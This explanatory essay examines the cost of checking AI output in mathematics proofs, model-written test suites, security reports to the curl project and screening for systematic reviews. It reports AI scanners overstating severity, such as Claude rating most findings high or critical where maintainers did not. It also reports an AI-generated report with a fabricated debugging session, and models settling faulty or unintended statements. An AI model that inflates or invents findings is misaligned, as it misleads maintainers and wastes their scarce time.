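Harder problems cost far more to solve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Paul Erdős's open problems, chose 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or $10,000 for each conjecture it settled.

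Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. This raised the number of conjectures settled to five and the total cost to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture. The model solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt could easily have missed those two. But 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. Repeated attempts can make up for an omission only if the model has some chance of success each time.

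Readers can seldom do this sort of accounting from announcements of famous results. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, "Successes are announced and failures are not." In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, the total was about 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

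OpenAI published its next large release without a complete machine check. The release, in October, contained 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at the time. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how other researchers have since used an AI system to write and check formal proofs for some of the rest.

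### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind. One Erdős problem concerns a set A of whole numbers and the set of all sums of two of its members. If those sums have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers, can A always be split into two parts whose own sums also have positive density? The share may approach a limit as the numbers grow, or keep fluctuating, in which case mathematicians distinguish an upper and a lower density.

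AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer is no if "density" means an exact limit. After the wording on Bloom's site changed to "upper density", the system proved that the answer is yes. Both proofs are correct. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the question is still open for lower density.

The choice of formal statement also affects how many problems count as solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and reported nine solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine and found that they belonged to seven problems, two of which remain open because the proofs cover only some parts or a variant. The choice of statement also mattered for Erdős problem 728, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution known. The initial proof settled one version of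 the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version, so a second formal proof was needed.

Two results from autumn 2026 show how important a theorem's formal statement can be. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof comes with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement matches the informal one. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Nobody could referee 17 million lines, but a reader who trusts the checker needs to examine only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. That is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of one well-known function, than for a theorem about fluids, which has to specify the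 space, the force and what counts as a solution.

The risk grows when a model writes the statements too. Google's Gemini wrote all 492 statements in *OEIS Open*. As a safeguard, Tsoukalas and colleagues made their system first prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence, and people reviewed the 44 statements it later settled. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a pipeline that adds numerical tests and a check for vacuous theorems, which are true only because they assert nothing, for example because no object satisfies their assumptions. Statements that its agents cannot easily fix go to a person.

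Adamczewski used the 492 statements without reviewing them again, and thinks it likely that some are faulty and that the faulty ones are easier to settle. If so, faulty statements will tend to be overrepresented among those a search settles. For example, if 5% of statements were faulty, and a model settled 80% of those and 25% of the sound ones, about 14% of its accepted proofs would be of faulty statements, nearly three times their share of the original set. In the one recheck available, Comparator rejected Opus 4.8's solutions to five of the 147 conjectures, and all five had an unusual defect in their Lean statements.

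### When people do the filtering

This effect had already appeared on a larger scale in a Google DeepMind project, with people instead of Lean doing the final check. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. An AI verifier inside the system discarded most of them, and mathematicians graded the rest.

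| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that the AI verifier passed | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| New solutions, complete or partial | 4 |

The precision of the graded list was therefore 31.5% if any valid proof counts, and 6.5% if the proof must answer the question Erdős meant. Its recall is unknown, because the team had too few experts to grade the 488 responses that the AI verifier rejected.

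Lean could have removed the 137 flawed proofs if Aletheia had been able to write its arguments in Lean. But it would still have accepted the 50 valid proofs of unintended statements, which made up 79% of the technically correct ones. Most of these arose because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site, so it used other legitimate meanings of technical terms. In some cases the site's version of a problem contained a copying error, and in one the mistake was in Erdős's own paper.

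The team spent more time finding out whether each solution answered the intended problem and whether someone had already published it than checking the mathematics. Nine of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature. One of those problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a later survey, still lists five. A result is new only if nothing like it exists in the literature, so, as with any list of omissions, a reviewer can disprove a claim of novelty with one example but can hardly confirm it.

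People also disagree about what counts as a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it and one rejected it, because at one step the model had appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it. Such grading also takes a lot of labour. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a later test, the second round of First Proof, in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems.

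Feng and colleagues concluded early in 2026 that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have solved nearly all of them. AI systems have since solved problems that experts had worked on for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Bloom, who had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, counts the disproof among three solutions that mark a turning point. One of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

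*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that turned a paper extending Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 into about 8,500 lines of Lean with no gaps. The Lean proof shows that the mathematics is correct, but not whether the model's original wording was rigorous enough.

### One agent to find errors and another to confirm them

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, expert referees are scarce, and large proving systems depend on AI reviewers, so developers have tried to build better ones. Danus, a system that Liu helped to develop, stores each lemma that an AI verifier accepts and builds further lemmas from them. In one five-day run it accumulated 3,157 lemmas, of which the final proof needed 499. The surplus did no harm beyond the resources spent on it. A false lemma, however, undermines every result that depends on it. Avestimehr and colleagues model this same kind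 of contamination.

One way to make an AI reviewer stricter is to split its job between two agents. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, in which a proposer goes through a proof piece by piece and lists everything that might be wrong. The proposer tries to miss as little as possible, so it may raise many false alarms. A validator then takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The design relies on the fact that models often recognise an error once it is pointed out, even if they could not find it themselves.

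The proposer's omissions are final, since the validator never sees an error that nobody proposed. Its false alarms put pressure on the validator. Suppose the proposer raises 20 groundless objections to a valid proof, and the validator wrongly upholds each with probability 1%. If these mistakes are independent, the system rejects the valid proof with probability

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

To keep that figure to 5%, the validator could uphold only about 0.26% of groundless objections. Wider coverage therefore requires a more accurate validator. OSVerify gets some of that accuracy by having the validator vote several times on each objection, and Liu reports that stricter limits on false alarms need more votes.

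The developers tested the design with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, on solutions to problems from the Putnam student competition, the Hard2Verify benchmark and First Proof. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54% | 0% |
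| Vote of 16 judgements | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| Proposer and validator | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| Proposer and specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by passing every solution. The proposer and validator also beat voting when both used the same amount of computing. Each test set contained only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only one or two wrong rejections, and the true false-alarm rate could be noticeably higher. Even the best version passed 38% of the invalid First Proof solutions, far more than a proof checker would.

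With stronger models, the method has found errors in real papers. Liu reports that OSVerify, one of the group's own systems, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

### When a model writes the test

Developers of everyday software rarely have a formal statement to prove, so they rely on test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Models now write many of these suites, and an error in a suite changes which programs count as correct.

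Chen and colleagues measured how much worse models are at writing such a check than at making the judgement themselves. They used 164 programming problems with extensive trusted tests, and collected 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs for them. In the judging task, a model read a problem and one program and decided whether the program was correct. In the authoring task, it saw only the problem and wrote a test suite, which the researchers ran on the same programs. The main comparison used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They repeated it with other open models and with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8.

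The Qwen models judged programs fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. Their test suites rejected about 94% or more of the incorrect programs but accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct ones. When neither model reasoned first, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of correct programs and Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. Of 164 suites examined from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 115 ran properly but rejected the problem's own reference solution because the model had worked out an expected output incorrectly.

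Making more attempts in a search doesn't necessarily make up for a strict filter, because the rejections are not independent. If a test suite lists the wrong output for some input, it rejects every program that handles that input correctly, however many the search produces. The suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, and the rest were mostly useless.

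This suggests running each suite on a solution known to be correct and discarding the suite if it rejects that solution. For the Qwen models, this filter reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of their suites survived. For Mistral 7B, the weakest of the models that wrote suites, 5% survived, and a quarter of those accepted every program.

Discarding so many suites is often unnecessary. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected output with the one the reference solution produced. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of incorrect programs, because the model had chosen inputs that exposed bugs even though it miscalculated the results.

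Both remedies need a correct program to start from, and producing one may be the whole purpose of the work. The test also makes them look somewhat better than they are, because it used programs written by Qwen models. The surviving Qwen suites rejected about 6% of correct programs by other models, up from 1%, and the share reached 16% for repaired suites by other authors.

Asking a model to review a check is a poor substitute for a known answer. In Chen and colleagues' test with planted errors, described earlier, the answer keys listed words with a given meaning. The two mid-sized models found added words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest Qwen model recovered more of the missing words (37.5%), but mainly by adding words freely. It added an average of more than five unsupported words to keys that were already complete, although a few of these may have been synonyms that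 the reference dictionary lacks.

Errors in a key can then pass into other models through training. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a model-written key or the reference key determined which answers earned a reward. On arithmetic questions, where the model-written key contained 93% of the right answers, models trained on it were 1.9 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the reference key. On synonyms, where it contained 51%, they were 18.5 points less accurate. The synonym result is less certain because the researchers scored answers against the same incomplete dictionary that supplied the reference key.

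In most of these results, the models wrote their suites or keys in one pass, without reasoning. The weakness is easy to avoid when a short rule defines the right answers. The smallest Qwen model had an F1 score of 0.26 when asked to list which of 15 words fit a rule, such as containing a double letter, but 0.999 when it wrote a short program to apply the rule. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.67 to 0.98, level with its score for judging them. Test suites have no such rule to apply, so their author must work out the expected behaviour from a description. On that task, reasoning helped Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

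## Security reports to open-source projects

A proof checker needs no human help, but a person has to read most security reports and decide whether they are right. Finding bugs seems to tolerate false alarms, because developers check each report before changing any code. The curl project's experience in 2025 and 2026 tested that tolerance. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. A small team of maintainers, who look after the code, decides which reports describe a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use.

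### Invented flaws and the end of the bounty

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk by Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development. Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability. Once people began to generate reports with AI, the share fell to one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 described a new attack on curl and included a session from a debugging tool, but the session was fake and the function it named did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on the report.

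Such reports are worth reading if the share that are real exceeds the break-even precision, which is the time one check takes divided by the value of one find in hours. Suppose a check takes the team three hours and a real vulnerability is worth 30 hours to them, so the break-even precision is 10%. For every 100 reports, the team gains 200 hours if one in six is real and loses 180 if one in 25 is. If a find were worth 100 hours, the break-even precision would drop to 3%, and even the reports of 2025 would be worth checking.

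The curl project paid senders a bounty of $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. If generating and sending a report takes $5 worth of effort, a $500 reward makes it worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%. On these assumptions, reports that are right between 1% and 10% of the time benefit the sender but leave the project worse off, and curl's rate of 3 to 5% was in that range.

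The curl project first tried to discourage careless senders. It asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Anyone it banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties because it was getting so many bad reports.

Brockmeier quotes Stenberg's early impression, from 4 February, that this "may not make much difference". An audience member at the talk worked on a project that had never offered a bounty, and its reports had still risen by 600%.

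Reports of invented flaws practically disappeared a few months later, in the spring, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn. Better models are probably a large part of the reason, though the end of the bounty may have contributed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities models found on the CyberGym test rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, also saw an improvement. He told Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, that the AI reports of about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's recent ones were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

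By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg described a confirmation rate of 11% as below the year's average, so the average was more than twice that of 2025. But the maintainers were receiving hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI and most accurate. Stenberg calls this a much harder problem than reports of invented flaws, because the team cannot in good conscience ignore reports that are right.

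### What counts as a false positive

Some AI tools were useful on curl even while the bounty was attracting bad reports. The security firm ZeroPath (2025) counted 170 valid bugs that its scanner had found by October 2025. Another firm, Aisle, has found curl flaws that led to 35 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which is more than any other group or person. The people running these tools knew how to use them and checked the results.

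In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, an AI model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report listing five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. It classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

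In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
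| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Precision if only vulnerabilities count | 20% | 11% |
| Precision if any real bug counts | 40% | 91% |

The completely wrong finding reported a flaw in sound code, and its suggested fix would have introduced that flaw. Accepting the fix would have done more harm than wasting an hour.

The OSS Scanner's precision was therefore 91% if all real bugs count, or 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Of the 45 findings, 41 were useful to a developer who wants to improve the code, but 40 were false alarms for a security team. The label matters because a vulnerability takes longer to handle than an ordinary bug. Someone has to assess its severity, work out which versions it affects, write a public advisory and request a CVE entry. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call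 bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

During the year, curl also raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability as reports accumulated. It might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with the old rate of one in six.

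The team had a reason to set a stricter standard. Many recent findings depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and no user had run into the problems. Under the earlier assumption that a find is worth 30 hours, a precision of 11% is just above break-even. If most of the accepted flaws are trivial, a find is worth much less, and the review takes more time than it is worth. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and another body would issue an entry for any real vulnerability that curl refused to register.

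### Why Anthropic's figures are so much higher

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the programme that distributes Mythos, reports a far better record across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed that 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings (94.2%) were valid.

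The dashboard's "true positives" include real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a project is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the kinds of attack it tries to prevent. Many of the 36 findings that curl classed as ordinary bugs would probably count as true positives by this definition. Counted this way, curl's figure of 91% is close to Anthropic's.

The security firm VulnCheck overlooks this difference in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which cites an interim count from curl as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate. In that count, the maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 OSS Scanner reports were not vulnerabilities. But only four of the 45 findings turned out not to be bugs, so at least 15 of the 19 described real bugs.

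The choice of findings and projects matters too. Anthropic's reviewers give priority to findings rated high or critical, while nearly all of the 45 that curl received were rated low. People and automated tools had also searched curl's code for years, which removes the easy finds and lowers the base rate. In a test of an early version of OSS Scanner that Pogorelec describes, professional testers assessed 97 high or critical findings from 48 projects and found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. Precision was 99% if duplicates count as correct and 88% if they don't, though a maintainer still has to spend time recognising a duplicate.

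Models also exaggerate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the same published findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. An inflated rating can push a minor flaw ahead of a serious one in the queue, even when both are real. Human reporters exaggerate too, and Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

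### From confirming flaws to fixing them

As the share of accurate reports rises, a team spends more of its time on repairs and less on rejecting false reports. Suppose again that each check takes three hours, and repairing a real problem takes ten. If 4% of 45 reports are real and the rest need no repair, the team spends 135 hours checking and 18 fixing. For the 45 OSS Scanner findings, 41 of which described real problems, checking would also take 135 hours, but repairs would take 410. The more accurate set would take about three and a half times as much work in total.

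curl's experience fits this pattern. Eleven of the bugs from the OSS Scanner email were still waiting for a repair on 18 November. Anthropic had supplied suggested patches with many of them. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the repair.

Anthropic's own records show a larger backlog. The May figures below for reported and patched flaws come from a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which quotes the dashboard as it was then.

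| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average weekly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws they had been told about but not patched, even if no more arrived. The backlog is probably somewhat less serious than this suggests, because maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing, some patches go uncounted, and patches naturally come later than reports.

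In May, Anthropic partly attributed the small number of patches to the standard 90 days that projects get before details become public. By November, that period had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only about 40% of them, or slightly more once duplicates are removed.

Repairs look even slower in VulnCheck's count. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of individual findings, and VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed there on 2 November, 15 more than in early September. Over the same period, the dashboard's total for patched flaws rose by 208 to 629. The ledger shows a finding's details only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reports, had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Cornelißen (2026) points out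 in *Glasswing* that neither number includes flaws that companies with access to Mythos have fixed in their own products.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a case where two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug. The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 therefore doesn't support VulnCheck's further inference that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Findings that repeat issues others already knew about are recorded as withdrawn, and VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawals for all reasons. Garrity does have direct evidence of the delay he describes, since projects had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

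The labour shortage is less severe where an organisation employs people to fix its own code. In the May update, Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers using another Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By contrast, volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Anthropic scans, and some asked the company to slow down its reports.

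Anthropic's capacity to check findings is still scarce, however. By October it had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed only about 6,000. By November it had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that reviewers had confirmed, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because some were duplicates. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same independent check. More reviewers could confirm more flaws, but that would not help a project that already has more confirmed flaws than it can fix.

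### Who pays for a false alarm

Anthropic sometimes pays outside firms to review a finding before it reaches maintainers. With OSS Scanner, the maintainers do that checking themselves. They have to opt in, can leave at any time, and receive reports sooner than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Max Dymond, another curl maintainer, applied for the project to join, but Stenberg writes that the team may reconsider if the findings remain so trivial.

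*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects before contacting anyone.

curl's maintainers had already reached their limit by the summer. They took the whole of July 2026 off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), describes how they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, and calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The price of such a pause is delay, since a real flaw that someone might have reported in July stayed open for longer. In August Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely. Companies that depend on curl could have bought support contracts, which remained in force during the break,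 but none signed up.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess the reports and fix the flaws. This spreads the work of dealing with false alarms over more people. It also gives attackers slightly more time to use a real flaw before users get the fix, so the project still handles serious flaws in private.

Another way to shift the burden to senders is to charge them. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a fee of $10 per report and a reward of $20 if the bug is real. A sender would then break even at a precision of 50%, ignoring the effort of writing the report. The fee would have stopped most invented reports in 2025, but it might also deter someone who has found a real flaw and is unsure of it. Stenberg told the audience that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit good ones.

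Proposed code changes (pull requests) burden curl's maintainers less than security reports do. The project has thousands of test cases, and a change that breaks one of them fails before a maintainer spends time on it. AI review tools also comment on pull requests and regularly point out real mistakes. This filtering resembles the machine checking of proofs, though passing the tests does not prove that a change is right or wanted. Written reports go through no comparable automatic check, so a person has to read even the worthless ones.

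It helps when a report includes a program that reproduces the problem, because an engineer can run it and see at once whether something goes wrong. Many of the invented flaws reported in 2025 would have failed this test. But running the program doesn't show whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or something the documentation already warns about. Most of the OSS Scanner findings that curl downgraded were reproducible bugs, and people still had to judge how much they mattered.

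### Missed flaws and filters that reject real ones

The five findings from the Mythos scan disappointed the curl team, which had expected a long list. A short list can mean that the code has few flaws, that the scanner missed many, or that it reported only high-confidence findings. Stenberg suspected a high threshold for reporting, because the report also described about 20 ordinary bugs and hardly any of those were false.

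curl had published 188 vulnerabilities when Stenberg wrote about the scan in May, and about 237 by the middle of October. Unless most of the additional flaws entered the code after the scan, Mythos missed dozens of them.

One of them was a flaw that curl rated high in severity, only the third since 2021. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it in September using OSS Scanner. It was an error in how curl handles memory, and the Mythos report had listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the faulty code was already there in May, the first scan missed the most important flaw found in curl that year. The discovery may also have been worth more to curl's users than all 45 findings in the November email, and a calculation that gives every find the same value would not reflect that difference.

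An overloaded project might use an AI filter to screen reports before maintainers see them. Such a filter might pass 90% of the reports that describe real problems and 10% of the others. If 4 reports in 100 are real, as in 2025, about 13 of the 100 get through. At three hours per check, this saves maintainers 260 hours, and the filter wrongly rejects an average of only 0.4 real problems. If 91 in 100 are real, as with OSS Scanner, the same filter saves only about 52 hours and rejects nine real problems. It would then do more harm than good if learning of an average problem were worth more than about six hours of maintainers' time. A filter that helps when most reports describe invented flaws can therefore become harmful as reports improve, even if its error rates stay the same.

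The signs a filter relies on can also become outdated. In the talk that Brockmeier covers, Stenberg listed signs of an AI-written report, such as excessive politeness, perfect English and great length. Rejecting reports with these signs would have removed much of the rubbish in 2025. By autumn 2026 every report curl received involved AI, so the same rule could also have rejected nearly all reports of real vulnerabilities.

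Rejecting unlikely scenarios carries a similar risk. Many of the reports that annoy Stenberg describe sequences of events that would almost never happen. But the serious flaw from September also required several unusual conditions at once, and the team judged a successful attack improbable. A filter instructed to discard far-fetched scenarios might have discarded that report too. Human reviewers also make this mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the findings its outside firms rejected may have been real. A project could estimate how often its filter rejects real flaws by having a maintainer read a random sample of the rejected reports, though this would take up some of the time the filter was supposed to save.

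## Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and often pools their results into one estimate (a meta-analysis). The reviewers search several databases with broad terms, screen the title and abstract of each record, and then read the full text of those that look relevant. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined 25 reviews from one American centre, covering 139,467 screened records. On average, 18% of records passed the abstract stage and 5.5% were included in the review.

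Keeping an irrelevant abstract adds a full text to read. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of seven minutes per reviewer for a full text and 0.9 minutes for an abstract. Dropping a relevant abstract removes a study from the review, which can change the review's conclusion, and usually nobody looks at that record again. If two people read each full text, each irrelevant abstract kept adds 14 minutes of work. A team that would spend 20 hours to avoid missing one study should therefore keep any abstract with more than about a 1.2% chance of being relevant (14 minutes divided by 1,200 minutes).

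Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that excluded everything would be right about 94.5% of the time on Wang's reviews. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that earlier evaluations of language models had mainly reported accuracy. More useful measures are recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, and specificity, the share of irrelevant records that a screener excludes.

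### The 95% target and what people achieve

Evaluations of screening tools often use 95% recall as a yardstick. *An evaluation of DistillerSR's machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening*, for example, measured how much people had to read to find 95% of the relevant records. The figure is a convention, and Thomas and Hair say in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform.

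Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, based its cut-offs for AI tools on a survey of what people expect from them. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with human reviewers during updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews. The study will drop a tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. About a quarter of the people surveyed expected recall below 80%, and about a quarter expected it above 95%. CESAR sets a minimum specificity for screening full texts but not for screening abstracts, where a false alarm matters less.

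The rule is lenient when there is little data. Cochrane would keep a tool that found 17 of 20 relevant studies, because the confidence interval for its recall reaches 97%. A tool that found 170 of 200 would have the same recall, 85%, but Cochrane would drop it because its interval would end at about 90%.

People who screen alone often fall short of the 95% target. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which single reviewers missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would both miss a relevant study only 1.8% of the time. That figure is within the trial's margin of error, but the mistakes are probably not fully independent, since an uninformative abstract can mislead both reviewers.

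*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected 23 cases in which one person screened a set of records. The screeners missed between 0 and 58% of studies, with a median of 5%.

Wang and colleagues report that a single reviewer's decision disagreed with the final list 10.8% of the time, counting both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. More than half of these errors must have been wrong inclusions. About 12.6% of records passed the abstract stage but did not make the final list, and at least one of the two reviewers must have voted for each of them, so wrong inclusions account for at least 6.3 of the 10.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues could not count records that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because those records were dropped from the process. Any test that treats human decisions as the right answers has the same limitation.

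### Tests of language models as screeners

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles and extract their data. On 32,357 records from five reviews, it had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human researchers working in pairs. At these rates, with 100 relevant and 5,000 irrelevant records, otto-SR would miss about 3 relevant records and wrongly keep 105 irrelevant ones, while the human pairs would miss about 18 and wrongly keep 95.

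The size of otto-SR's lead depends on a weak human result. The pairs in the randomised trial had a recall of 97.5%, slightly better than otto-SR's, although they screened different records. otto-SR's developers ran the comparison themselves and used the original reviews' decisions as the right answers.

The otto-SR system also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. This took two days, according to Cao's later conference summary. A revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. The median number of studies that otto-SR wrongly excluded was 0 per review, and the upper quartile was 0.25, which suggests that about three of the 12 reviews lost at least one study but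 doesn't show how many they lost.

Other systems also had high recall in tests, but it varied more. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. At the abstract stage, Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90 to 100% of the relevant studies, depending on the review, and reduced the reading by 65 to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the reading most, by 76 to 99%, but found only 77 to 89% of the relevant studies.

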